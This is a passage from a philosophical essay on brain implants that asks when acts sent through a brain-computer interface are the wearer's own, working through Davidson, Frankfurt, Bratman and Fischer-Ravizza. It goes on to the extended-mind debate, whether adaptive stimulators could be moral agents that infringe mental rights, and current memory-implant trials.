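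A change in what a patient cares about is not always a fault in the treatment, either. In Kiener and Douglas's story, Victor had used music partly to cope with bipolar disorder. A man who no longer needs it for that might lose interest in the piano for a good reason.

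## When is an act carried out through an implant the wearer's own?

Victor's doctors could not be sure that his indifference to the piano was his own. The same doubt can arise about a single act that takes less than a second. Philosophers have long tried to say what separates the things people do from the things that happen to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions coughing, sneezing and thrashing about in a seizure, which people "do" in a minimal sense, though they are usually passive throughout.

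An implant can make it harder to tell whether an act is the wearer's own, as an invented case shows. Leah cannot speak or move her hands, and her implant turns her attempted speech into text messages. Her brother writes that he will miss her birthday again. The implant sends the reply, "Then don't bother coming at all." About 300 milliseconds later, Leah becomes aware of wanting to send those words, and that evening she tells a friend that she meant them.

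Nobody has reported such a case. The delay is plausible, because Nancy Smith's implant was hundreds of milliseconds ahead of her, but Smith had already decided to play. Leah may also have decided before the message was sent. Or her anger may have been building without any decision, or she may have been composing a reply she would never have sent.

Whether the message was hers depends on which of these is true, and partly on what the question means. Different philosophical accounts address when an event is an action at all, when an action expresses what the person really wants, and when the person deserves blame for it.

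### Caused by her reasons

Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that people act when their reasons cause what they do. For him, a reason is a favourable attitude towards a kind of act, together with a belief that this act is of that kind. In an example from *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, someone flips a switch because they want to turn on the light and believe that this will do it. Leah wanted her brother to know how hurt she was, and believed that these words would tell him. If that desire and belief caused the message, she sent it. She need not have been aware of them at the time, so the 300 milliseconds make no difference in themselves.

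However, the reasons have to cause the act in the right way. Davidson later described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows he could let go, and this thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His wish caused the result he wanted, but he did not drop the man on purpose. Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, calls this an accident, not an action. Philosophers call such a route from wish to result a deviant causal chain. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, explain "the right way" as a chain that is not deviant, but this does not tell us what makes a chain deviant. Davidson despaired of spelling out the difference.

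An implant adds places where the chain can go wrong. Suppose Leah's anger makes her motor cortex more active in general, and a decoder trained while she was calm mistakes the surge for a command to send. Her anger caused the message and the message matched her wish, but she didn't send it, just as the climber didn't let go. A common fix is to require that the result would have changed if the details of the person's intention had changed. If Leah had intended something milder, the surge would still have sent whatever was in the draft. A decoder that followed her attempt at each word would have sent the milder version, so it would pass this test even if it acted early.

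People also want to do many things they never decide to do. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* notes that many causal theorists require an intention or plan, whereas Davidson's original version required only the want and the belief. On these later versions, an implant that acted on Leah's anger before she had formed an intention skipped a necessary step, even if she was about to form one.

### Guided while it happens

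Harry Frankfurt rejected the causal approach in *The Problem of Action* (1978). He argued that whether a movement is an action depends on how the person is related to it while it is under way. On his view, behaviour is purposive when some mechanism would correct it if it went off course, and it is an action when the person provides that guidance. Carter recounts Frankfurt's contrasting example of a pupil that widens as the light fades. The widening has a purpose, but the person does not guide it.

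Frankfurt's best-known example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and does nothing. The car is still moving under the driver's guidance, because the driver is prepared and able to intervene.

A decoder that corrects its own errors resembles the pupil in that it keeps the output on course without the wearer guiding it. Leah could not stop or change her message, which went out before she was aware of wanting to send it. By this standard she did not send it, even if she had firmly decided to. That seems too strict, since a darts player cannot steer the dart after letting go either, but the player does guide the arm that throws it. If Leah was trying to say the words, a defender of Frankfurt could call the attempt her action and the sending its result, but if she was only getting angry, she was not guiding anything.

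A small change to the device would make her more like the driver. Suppose it shows the words on her screen for three seconds before sending them, and she reads them and does nothing, though she could have stopped them. She has to be able to stop them in time, so a cancel button that takes her five seconds to reach would not make the message hers.

### A desire she endorses

A person can guide an act and still feel at odds with it. Frankfurt addressed this in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about which of their desires should move them to act. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he has not endorsed.

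Leah may want to hurt her brother and also want to be someone who does not act on that wish. If so, the message went against her will in Frankfurt's sense, even though it exactly matched one of her desires. An implant that detected her wish to hurt him would have detected a real desire. To determine whether she endorsed that desire, the implant would also need to detect her attitude towards it, but the decoders described so far are trained on sounds or movements.

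Someone may endorse a desire that they could not have resisted. Frankfurt regards a willing addict, who is glad of his craving, as responsible for taking the drug. Greenspan explains that Frankfurt ties moral responsibility to acting freely and does not require free will for it. So if Leah endorsed her anger, the message could be hers even if she was too angry to have done anything else.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority to represent the person. Brain stimulation makes this a practical worry, since the current that made Bejjani's patient despair also changed her view of her whole life. If a stimulator made Leah angry and made her approve of her anger, she would meet Frankfurt's condition, because his 1971 account places no requirement on where the approval comes from.

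### A place in her plans

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) offers a way to give more weight to what a person wanted over a longer period. For Bratman, an intention is a commitment within a larger plan. People make plans so that they do not have to decide everything again at each moment. A plan needs to be consistent with the person's other plans and beliefs, and fairly stable, though a good reason can justify reconsidering it. Bratman later used such commitments, including general policies about which desires to act on, to explain what it is for people to govern themselves.

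If Leah resolved last month never to answer her brother until she had slept on it, the message conflicts with that policy. On a view like Bratman's, it therefore has a weaker claim to express where she stands, even if she sincerely wanted to send it for half a second. If she had instead planned for weeks to tell him not to come, the message would fit her plan.

But a plan usually leaves the timing open. Leah might have intended to tell him after her birthday, when their mother would not be caught in the middle. An implant that carried out the plan as soon as it detected the words would have set the timing, which the plan had left to her. Three hundred milliseconds would hardly matter if she was already carrying out the plan, but they might matter a great deal if she was still deciding when to.

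### A process that responds to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person is morally responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. To test the first condition, one imagines situations in which the same process operates but there is good reason to do something else. The person must recognise such reasons in a regular and intelligible way, and must act on one in at least one of these situations. A compulsion that no reason could shift would fail this test.

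If Leah's brother had written that he was in hospital, she would presumably not have become angry and the implant would have sent nothing. The process that began with his message therefore responded to reasons. Suppose instead that he mentioned the hospital in a second message, which arrived just as her anger peaked. With working hands she might have stopped before pressing a key, but the implant had already replied. If the process began only when the decoder detected the reply, it was much less responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for where a process begins, and with an implant the starting point can change the verdict.

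On their account, a process becomes a person's own when the person takes responsibility for it. To do this, people must see themselves as the source of what the process produces and accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for the results, and they need evidence for both beliefs. Most people do this for their ordinary ways of deciding while growing up, but a wearer has to do it again for the implant as an adult. If Leah has used the implant for two years and knows that it sometimes replies as soon as a sentence forms, she may have made this process her own. But if last night's software update made it act earlier and nobody told her, she has taken responsibility for a different process from the one that sent the message.

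### An implant on standby

Fischer and Ravizza's focus on the process that actually operated comes from an argument in Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will manipulate Jones's brain to make him decide to do it and do it. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones seems fully responsible, although he could not have done otherwise.

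Di Nucci notes that Fischer's version of Frankfurt's example already gives Black a device in Jones's brain, so it is easy to adapt. Suppose someone has programmed Leah's implant to detect when she is about to decide against sending an angry reply, and to stimulate her brain so that she decides to send it. Leah decides on her own to send the reply, and the implant only transmits her words. On Frankfurt's argument, she is as responsible as she would have been without the program.

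Di Nucci replies that this argument conflicts with Frankfurt's own 1978 account. If Black took over, Jones would guide nothing, and treating him as the agent would be like blaming a policeman's baton instead of the policeman. So it is false that Jones would have done the deed either way. By the same reasoning, Leah could not have stopped the angry message from reaching her brother, but she could have avoided sending it, because she would not have been the sender if the implant had taken over.

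Di Nucci considers the objection that Black might intervene only briefly, like a passenger who grabs the wheel to make the car take an exit and then lets the driver carry on. Di Nucci answers that Jones would return to his original course, so Black would have to keep intervening, which amounts to taking over. This answer is less convincing for an implant that can change moods. If one burst of current left Leah furious for an hour, she would not want to return to her earlier decision, and she might write the rest of the quarrel without further stimulation.

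Another reply, associated with Robert Kane and David Widerker, is about how Black knows what Jones will decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before one of the decisions. If the twitch guarantees the decision, the decision was settled before Jones made it, and people who think responsibility requires an open choice will not agree that he was responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided otherwise.

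A real implant would not have such a reliable sign. The program that Fried and colleagues trained to detect coming key presses made mistakes, and its task was easier than predicting a change of mind. So a standby implant would miss some changes of mind. It would also sometimes intervene when Leah was going to send the message anyway, and the current would produce a decision she would have reached for her own reasons. She might never find out whether the current or her own reasons had produced it.

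Neither reply gives much reason to excuse Leah when the standby program stays idle. She wrote the message for her own reasons and meant to send it. But she had no control over whether an angry message went out, because one would have gone whatever she wanted. An act can be a person's own even when the person does not control its outcome. A record of a hundred messages might show no interventions, and testers would discover the program only if they got her to decide against sending one.

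Di Nucci adds in a footnote that, on the guidance account, Black seems to take part even when he does nothing, because he is as ready to intervene as the coasting driver. If that is right, whoever programmed Leah's implant also takes part whenever she sends an angry message.

### Acting without moving

Most philosophers of action have had bodily movements in mind. Steinert, Bublitz, Jox and Friedrich, in *Doing Things with Thoughts* (2019), asked which events produced through a BCI count as actions. They did not think the lack of bodily movement was a problem, because on a causal theory an event's cause makes it an action. But they excluded events from passive BCIs, which monitor states such as stress or tiredness and require no mental effort from the user. If Leah's implant replied because it had detected anger, sending the message was not her action, just as blushing is not an action.

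They also argued that a person can act through a BCI only by doing something else. Most people simply raise an arm, whereas a BCI user raises a robotic arm by imagining a movement. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu take this further in *When Thinking is Doing* (2020). They suggest that someone catching a ball thinks about the ball, while someone catching it with a BCI has to think about controlling the device. The user's act may therefore be closer to operating a machine than to catching a ball.

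This describes a person who imagines moving a foot in order to click. It fits T15 less well, because he produces a word by trying to say it. Practice may also narrow the gap between what a person imagines and what the implant does. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, said that "it just became intuitive for me to imagine the cursor moving" (quoted in Mehta, 2025, *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*).

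Steinert and colleagues also claimed that BCIs avoided the puzzle Libet raised, because unconscious preparation could not move the device and the user had to give a conscious command. Three years later, Aflalo and colleagues weakened this claim by showing that a simple decoder could produce a shrug from planning activity alone.

This work also uses the distinction between executory and guidance control, which van Stuijvenberg and colleagues applied to speech, along with veto control, the power to stop something already under way. Steinert and colleagues suggest that an event can be an action if the person starts or guides it, but that if the person could only have stopped it, it might at most be an omission. If Leah watched her message for three seconds and let it go, they would probably say that she had failed to stop it, whereas Frankfurt's example of the driver suggests that she had guided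 it. But unlike the driver, who can also steer, Leah can only cancel. Either way, people often deserve blame for what they knowingly let happen.

### Neural states that nobody fully controls

Rainey and colleagues judge responsibility by how much control people had and how well they could foresee the result. They compare two men who each punch someone during an argument and then say they did not mean to. Sam uses his own arm, and few people would believe him. Bob uses a robotic arm that responds when he vividly imagines a movement, so he might have imagined the punch involuntarily, or the decoder might have mistaken one signal for another.

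Rainey and colleagues point out that a BCI is hard to master, that its processing partly determines the output, and that involuntary brain activity can set it off, all of which seem to reduce the user's responsibility. But they add that users know about these limits, so using the device at all might be reckless, like driving without having learned how.

One proposed solution makes responsibility depend on why the person uses the device. Nina needs a BCI-controlled wheelchair to live as she wants, while Rick uses one for fun. If each accidentally runs into someone, Rick deserves more blame because he did not need to take the risk. Nina is blameless if the chair malfunctioned or responded too slowly. She is responsible if she failed to consider the chance of hitting someone, and possibly if steering took so much of her attention that she did not notice the bystander.

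Leah has no other way to write to her brother, so on this view she deserves the same allowance as Nina when the implant misfires. Her need for the implant affects how harshly others should judge an accident, but it does not help establish whether the message was an accident. Rainey and colleagues do not extend the allowance to deliberate crimes.

*Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* argues, by contrast, that people who depend on BCIs seem to deserve more blame than others only because of factors beyond their control. For example, if Leah had a sister without an implant who thought the same furious sentence, their brother would never know.

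### A thought she was only entertaining

The case is hardest if Leah was composing a reply in her head that she never meant to send, as many people do to calm down. Rainey and colleagues point out that silent speech meant for a device may resemble ordinary inner speech closely enough for a speech implant to say both aloud.

Rainey and colleagues doubt that a better decoder can fully solve the problem of telling a plan from the start of an act. A person can intend to make coffee the whole time they read the newspaper. At some point they put the paper down and get up, but it is not clear that their intention changed at that moment. Rainey and colleagues call whatever turns a standing intention into action the "I" factor, and say that nobody knows what it is in the brain. A decoder that cannot detect it cannot reliably make the distinction.

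Mehta applies a similar argument to Arbaugh, who played chess through his implant in a livestream in March 2024. Suppose Arbaugh imagines advancing a pawn to d3, then to d4, and settles on d3. Considering a move and imagining it in order to play it activate overlapping parts of the brain, so the implant might play d4. Mehta calls this the contemplation conundrum and describes the resulting move as voluntary but unintentional. It may be clearer to say that Arbaugh would have meant to consider d4 but not to play it.

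Designers might try to solve the problem by making the implant respond only to the strongest signals, assuming that people imagine a move more vividly when they mean to make it. Mehta replies that vividness varies greatly between people, and that no study has shown that a stronger signal means a real intention. She proposes studying people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images at will, to see what remains without them.

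The chess example is not evidence that this has happened, because Arbaugh described imagining the cursor moving, which is different from thinking about a pawn on d4. The risk is greater for a decoder that detects goals or silent words. Nancy Smith's opt-out trials also give some evidence that the brain separates idle thoughts from commitments. But she had no reason to dwell on a movement she was skipping, whereas Leah might go over her furious reply repeatedly.

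If Leah was only rehearsing, sending the message was not her own act on any of the accounts described here. She did not intend to send it, was not guiding its transmission and had no plan that included sending it. Rainey and colleagues suggest that a speech implant could let its user hear the proposed words first, although this would probably make it slower than normal conversation. For a robotic arm, they think an extra step could tire the user and rule out urgent movements.

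### "I meant it"

Leah's statement that evening could be a report of what she wanted when the message was sent, or a decision to stand by it now. As a report, it is weak evidence. In interviews by Kögel and colleagues, a match between an output and what users had in mind was one of the things associated with their feeling that they had caused it. So if the message suited her mood, Leah would probably feel that she had sent it, even if a surge of anger had triggered the decoder by mistake.

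Wearers may also be more willing to claim some results than others. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, an editorial in the journal *NanoEthics*, describes a German survey by Schmid, Friedrich, Kessner and Jox that found strong support for holding BCI users responsible for what they do through the device. It adds that in another study by the same researchers, users tended to deny responsibility for unsuccessful or harmful actions. Leah, for example, might have blamed the implant if the quarrel with her friend had ended badly.

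Under most of the accounts, her statement comes too late to count as a decision. They also differ on whether she could have made the message hers by deciding beforehand.

| Account | Can endorsing the message afterwards make it her act? | Is a decision made in advance enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | No, because it cannot change what caused the message | Yes, if the decision causes the message in the right way |
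| Frankfurt (1978) | No, because it cannot change who guided it | No, she must also be able to intervene at the time |
| Frankfurt (1971) | Not on the 1971 account, which concerns the desire that moves her when she acts | Only if she still endorses that desire |
| Bratman | No, though she can make it part of her later plans | Often, if the plan covers this message and she has no good reason to reconsider |
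| Fischer and Ravizza | No, though it may help to make the process her own in future | Only if the process is her own and still responds to reasons |

Frankfurt's endorsement account leaves the most room for disagreement about whether Leah can make the message her own afterwards. He later wrote that people become responsible for their actions by identifying with the desires behind them, however they came to do so. On this view, Leah might be able to claim the message that evening. But then she could also claim a pure misfire, as long as she liked the result, and there would be no difference between sending a message and being pleased that it was sent.

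More plausibly, endorsement adds a new act. An employer who discovers that an assistant has sent a letter without asking can stand by it or withdraw it. The employer is responsible for that choice but did not send the letter. Leah's decision not to apologise is certainly hers, and her brother can reasonably hold it against her.

Advance decisions are a better reason to call an act the wearer's own, but much depends on what the wearer decided. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a review of the ethical literature, reports a debate about whether choosing to have a BCI makes the user responsible for everything it does. Some ethicists compare the user to the owner of a dog. An owner may be responsible for a bite without having bitten anyone, so the comparison doesn't show that the implant's acts are the user's own. By agreeing to surgery, Leah may have accepted responsibility for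 the implant's mistakes without making each mistake her own act.

A more specific decision gives a stronger reason to call the message hers. She might have resolved that morning to tell her brother not to come if he cancelled again. An implant that sent those words when he cancelled would then be carrying out her decision, even if she wasn't aware of wanting to send them at that moment, and on most of these accounts the message would be hers. But she made the resolution without knowing why he would cancel. If he had written from a hospital bed, she would have wanted to reconsider, and an implant that replied at once would have given her no chance to.

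## Is the implant part of its wearer or a separate agent?

Some philosophers would count a device like Leah's implant as part of her mind, much like the areas of the brain that find words. Others think a device that learns and acts by itself could be a separate agent. If the implant is part of Leah, a message it sends too early is her own slip, like blurting something out. If it is a separate agent, the message is closer to something another person said in her name.

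### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the best-known case for counting devices as part of the mind. It uses the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to turn a shape in their imagination but only about 300 milliseconds to turn it on the screen, including the time to select the button. They turn shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. They argued that if turning a shape with the implant counts as part of the player's thinking, turning it with the button does too, because the only difference is that one happens inside the head and the other outside.

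Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the exhibition too, remembers the address and goes. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready to use. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They conclude that part of his belief is in the notebook.

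Clark and Chalmers think that only some of the information a person looks up is part of that person's mind. Otto's case is clear because his notebook is constantly available and he rarely acts without consulting it, he can use it easily, he automatically trusts what it says, and he wrote the information down because he had endorsed it earlier. They are less sure that the last feature is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. The notebook still counts if Otto briefly loses access to it, just as Inga keeps her beliefs while she is asleep.

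| Condition | Closed-loop stimulator | BCI with a chatbot that drafts replies |
|---|---|---|
| Constantly available | Yes, while it is switched on | Mostly, as long as both the implant and the chatbot work |
| Easily used | It works without effort, but the wearer cannot consult it | Yes, though changing a draft takes work |
| Automatically trusted | The wearer has nothing to accept or doubt, because the current changes anyway | Not if the wearer checks each draft |
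| Endorsed earlier | The wearer agreed to the treatment, but not to each change in current | The wearer may have supplied some of the content, but not the new wording or claims |

The conditions fit the stimulator poorly because they are about beliefs, and the stimulator stores nothing for its wearer to look up. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two parts of the original argument, one about processes that contribute to thinking and one about stored beliefs, both outside the brain. A stimulator fits the first part better. But its wearer's judgement still plays a smaller role than Otto's does, because the device acts without waiting for it.

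The chatbot comes closer to Otto's notebook, but it fails the condition of automatic trust if Bradford Smith reads its drafts critically. If he stopped checking them, it would meet that condition, but he would have less control over what he said. There would then be a stronger case for counting the chatbot as part of his mind, even though it would be more likely to misrepresent him. The condition of earlier endorsement limits this problem, because Smith has never accepted a claim that the chatbot has just made up. The personal model he would like would better meet this condition.

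### Connected to the mind, or part of it?

A common objection is that being coupled to a process does not make something part of it. A sedative drip, for example, may affect someone's thinking all day without being part of that thinking. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa are the philosophers most associated with this objection, and they wrote the chapter "Defending the Bounds of Cognition" in Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010). They also argue that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people give them meaning, whereas thoughts have meaning without anyone interpreting them.

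Defenders of the extended mind reply that their argument depends on the role something plays, not just on whether it is connected. A single neuron does not believe anything either, but it belongs to the mind because of what it does in a larger system. Otto's notebook guides his actions as a memory would, and neither the drip nor a guidebook he consulted once has a comparable role.

Some philosophers still worry that this includes too much, a problem they call "cognitive bloat". In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) describe a stricter condition from Orestis Palermos, under which a person and a device form one system only if each continuously influences the other while they perform a task. This excludes a camera used for a single picture. Tesink's team suggests that a depression implant like Sarah's might meet the condition after a while,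 because the device responds to her brain activity and changes it.

But continuous influence does not show what kind of process the two are carrying out together. Otto's notebook contains information about a museum and guides him to it, as a belief would. Sarah's implant applies a rule about when to send current. That could be part of how her mind regulates her mood or more like a very well-timed drug, and the conditions proposed so far are not enough to decide which.

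Even if her implant were part of her mind, she would not necessarily control it. The extended mind argument is about what makes up a person's mind, and much of the mind does not do what the person wants. People don't choose which memories come back in the middle of the night, and they don't choose to have panic attacks, even though the brain activity behind them is their own.

### Could a stimulator be a moral agent?

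Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, consider whether some devices are themselves agents. In their view, an autonomous agent must interact with objects or other agents, have a reliable capacity to make decisions, be the actual source of particular actions, and act in accord with its beliefs. They think a machine could easily meet every condition except the last. A thermostat "believes" that a room is too hot only in a very stretched sense, but they find talk of beliefs more plausible when a system learns and even its engineers cannot fully predict its behavior.

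They conclude that an adaptive device of this kind "certainly seems to satisfy our criteria for moral agency". In places they hedge this, calling the device's autonomy limited and comparing it with a person's only at the level of agency, not of reflection on whether an action is right. They also acknowledge that a programmer decides how much freedom to give the device.

The argument has two weaknesses. None of the four criteria concerns right or wrong, so meeting them would not obviously make something a moral agent. Unpredictability is also a poor sign of agency, since nobody can fully predict the weather and the weather is not an agent. Nor would the claim cover a stimulator that follows a fixed rule. Kellmeyer and colleagues say that few people would call a device autonomous if it simply sent a pulse whenever brain activity crossed a threshold. Sarah's implant works much like that, so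 there is very little reason to call it a separate agent, though there may be some reason to call it part of her.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had already proposed a more general account in 2004, based on what a system does rather than whether it has a mind. On their account, an agent is interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its own state without an outside prompt) and adaptive (experience can change the rules it follows). A moral agent is one whose actions have morally good or bad effects. A stimulator that learned new patterns of current could qualify as a moral agent, because its pulses can relieve or cause suffering.

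Critics such as Kenneth Himma think moral agency requires much more. On what Himma calls the standard account, a moral agent acts by moral rules. Most philosophers think this requires moral reasoning, and therefore rationality and consciousness. A stimulator can keep its current below a safe limit, but it does not understand why harming someone would be wrong and could not treat that as a reason to stop. Floridi and Sanders reply that a machine could be the source of a moral wrong without deserving blame for it.

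Some defenders of the functional view add that calling a device an agent can be useful because it draws attention to decisions that no person made. A log of what the software did and why would provide the same practical benefit without requiring anyone to call the software a moral agent.

### Patient X

In their 2026 paper in *AJOB Neuroscience*, Tesink and colleagues ask what would follow if the functional view were right. They acknowledge that this view is contested and assume that a learning stimulator can have a minimal kind of moral agency, enough to infringe someone's rights but not necessarily enough to deserve blame.

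Mental rights include the rights to mental integrity and freedom of thought. People usually hold such rights against other moral agents. A flash of lightning that triggers a seizure affects the person's mind but infringes no right. People also infringe no right when they upset themselves by recalling a traumatic memory, because it is doubtful that they have rights against themselves, and they can waive any they do have. So a device could infringe its wearer's mental rights only if it were a moral agent separate from the wearer.

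The paper's example is an imaginary woman with depression, patient X. She agrees to an implant that learns from her brain activity and adjusts its stimulation. Her doctors explain that it will act on the serotonin system, as her earlier antidepressants did. Several months later, the device detects the start of a depressive episode and stimulates her dopamine-based reward circuits instead. The episode does not develop, but X becomes euphoric and impulsive and has less control over herself.

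Tesink and colleagues argue that X's consent did not cover this. They compare the device to a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst and decides mid-operation to perform another, non-urgent procedure. They also doubt that the designer or doctor is infringing her rights, because the designer has less and less control as the algorithm learns and the doctor may not know what the device has done until afterwards. A doctor who could switch the device off but doesn't might share responsibility, though failing to stop an infringement is different from committing it.

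Whether the device infringed X's rights then depends on how it is related to her, and the paper considers three possibilities:

- **Two agents.** X and the device act separately. The device interferes with her mind just as another person could, and if she has not consented, it infringes her rights.
- **One agent.** The device has become part of X's own agency. The euphoria is then no more an infringement than a memory that comes to mind uninvited.
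- **A hybrid agent.** X and the device sometimes act separately and sometimes as one. The device infringes her rights only if they were acting separately when it changed the stimulation.

In support of the one-agent view, the paper quotes the philosopher Walter Glannon, who sees no fundamental difference between sharing control with a device and sharing it with the brain's own unconscious processes. An objection is that X's actions might not be properly hers if they resulted from the device's states, because this could be another deviant causal chain. A defender might have to reply that the device is part of her mind as well as her agency.

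The hybrid view is the hardest to apply. When two people move a table together, each knows what the other is trying to do. Tesink and colleagues point out that X is unlikely to know what her device is "trying" to do, because she cannot follow its calculations. So it is unclear whether X and her device could act together in the usual sense, or how anyone would tell when they had stopped.

The paper does not choose between these views. It concludes that mental rights apply to a device only to the extent that it is a distinct agent, so theories of rights cannot settle such cases without a theory of how to count agents. Treating every change as a possible infringement could lead to misplaced accusations, but wearers could be left unprotected if no change counts as one. The journal labels the paper a target article, which invites commentaries, but none appear to have been published yet.

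### The closer the device, the weaker the right

The one-agent view has the uncomfortable consequence that a device could stop infringing its wearer's rights by interfering more. Tesink and colleagues say the view is most plausible when a device plays a large part in producing the wearer's mental states. So a stimulator that altered X's mood once a month could infringe her rights, while one that produced most of her moods might not be able to.

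The team's 2024 paper reaches what looks like the opposite result, because it considers threats from other people. If an implant is part of the wearer's mind, the right to mental integrity protects the implant too. The paper applies this to Patient 6, the woman who felt that her seizure-warning device had become part of her, and who had to have it removed when the manufacturer ran into financial difficulties. On the usual view, removing it might infringe her right because of the anguish that followed. On the extended mind view, the removal itself could be an infringement, even if she had felt nothing. (The paper describes current as having altered her brain, but her implant delivered none.)

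Together, the two papers imply that close integration gives the wearer more protection against outsiders but none against the device. One way to avoid this is to require more than influence before a device counts as part of someone. Clark and Chalmers's condition of earlier endorsement would help if it applied to each new kind of stimulation and not just to the implant as a whole. X had endorsed treatment through the serotonin system, so that treatment might have become part of her, but she had never endorsed the switch to the reward circuits. However, Clark and Chalmers were less sure of this condition than of their others.

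Another answer is that X has rights against the people who make and run the device, whatever the device itself is. Tesink and colleagues are too quick to set these people aside. The implant could stimulate X's reward circuits only because someone had placed electrodes where they could affect those circuits and had allowed the software to use the electrodes that way. Clinics already limit how far adaptive stimulators for Parkinson's disease can change the current. If X agreed to one kind of treatment and received a device that could switch to another, the people who supplied it arguably went beyond her consent, even if they did not choose when it switched.

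This deals with X's case as the paper describes it, but not every case. If the stimulation had stayed within limits she had accepted and still changed her in a way nobody could have foreseen, no person would have infringed her rights, and on the one-agent view neither would the device. She would be in much the same position as someone whose illness had changed their mood. She could still ask her doctors to reset the device, and they would have good reason to do it, whether or not the law required it.

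But if the device were part of her mind, resetting it without her agreement would interfere with her mind. She might well refuse while she was euphoric, and her doctors would be unable to tell whether the implant had produced her refusal, just as Victor's doctors could not tell whether his implant had produced his consent.

### Acting with help

On the views so far, help from a device is either the wearer's own activity or someone else's. Goering and colleagues, who raised the worry about taking people "out of the loop" in a 2017 paper, use a relational model of agency and identity there instead. On this model, acting for oneself can include relying on others. Goering, Brown and Klein later wrote, in a paper that Tesink and colleagues quote, that agency often involves other people recognising one's intentions and helping to carry them out. A device might give similar help. The wearer would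 then need some new skills, such as noticing how the device affects them and listening when family members tell them they have changed.

The view that the implant is a separate helper fits many BCI wearers better than the alternatives do. T15's language models help him finish sentences he is trying to say, and he can correct the result. The sentences are his even if the software is not part of his mind, just as a person who dictates a letter is its author although someone else types it. Because the helper remains separate, the wearer can still object to what it does.

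In *Neuroessentialism in discussions about the impact of closed loop technologies*, Racine, Quintal and Sample (2017) criticise Goering and colleagues for mixing accounts that give the brain very different degrees of importance. They say this led Goering's team to conclude wrongly that closed-loop devices outside the brain raise no significant issues for agency and identity. Their counterexample is the artificial pancreas, which measures blood sugar and delivers insulin automatically. If agency depends on a person's relationships with whatever supports them, it should not matter much whether the support is in the brain. Someone with diabetes also has to decide how far to rely on a device that acts without their confirmation.

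Someone who takes a relational view still has to distinguish help from interference. Patient X's stimulator prevented the depression she wanted to avoid, but in a way she had not agreed to and might have rejected. A human helper could have asked her first, or noticed that she was behaving oddly and stopped. The stimulator could have done either only if its designers had built in a way to ask her or to detect that something was wrong.

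A person and a helper do not become a single agent just because they are close. A person who spells out words by blinking may have a partner who has guessed the ends of their sentences for years and is usually right. If the partner stopped waiting for the blink that confirms each guess, the partner would be speaking for the other person, who would have good reason to complain.

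## Would the wearer still decide if the implant did the thinking?

Someone who spells by blinking can correct a partner who guesses the wrong ending, but would find it much harder to correct one who had worked out what they ought to think. No existing implant reasons for its wearer. The closest implants affect how well a person remembers or concentrates, and researchers have tested them mainly in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures.

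### What cognitive implants do now

In 2018 Robert Hampson and his colleagues reported a trial of a memory implant that records from the hippocampus, a part of the brain people need to form new memories. A model learned how firing in one region of the hippocampus leads to firing in the next. The system then used activity in the first region to predict the pattern in the second in real time, and delivered the predicted pattern as pulses of current. The review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* reports an improvement of about 35% on a short memory task in eight patients, but notes that nobody has established how general the effect is.

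That system took no account of what the patient was trying to remember. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attempt by Hampson's team to strengthen particular kinds of memory. Fourteen patients looked at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles while the team recorded from the hippocampus. For each patient, the researchers derived a firing pattern for each category and removed whatever the categories had in common. In a later session, they delivered the matching pattern for four seconds when a picture appeared, and tested whether the patient recognised the picture among new ones.

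Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, 37.9% of combinations changed, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one. Most combinations still showed no clear effect, and memory got worse in some. Roeder and colleagues say their patterns were not accurate enough for consistent improvement.

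The researchers hope that a future device could favour the memories that matter most, such as a child's name or whether the stove is still on. In the experiment, a script determined which pattern to deliver. In daily life, the wearer or the software would have to determine which memories matter. If the software did, the wearer would have trouble noticing what it had passed over, since people rarely know what they have failed to remember.

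Other systems wait for a sign that the brain needs help. The review *Neuroprosthetics* describes how Ezzyat and colleagues stimulated the side of the brain only when a program detected that a patient was storing information poorly. This improved later recall more consistently than stimulation given regardless of the brain's state. *Augmenting hippocampal–prefrontal neuronal synchrony during sleep enhances memory consolidation in humans* describes a system that gave 18 patients about 90 minutes of precisely timed stimulation while they slept, so they could not have approved or refused any particular pulse.

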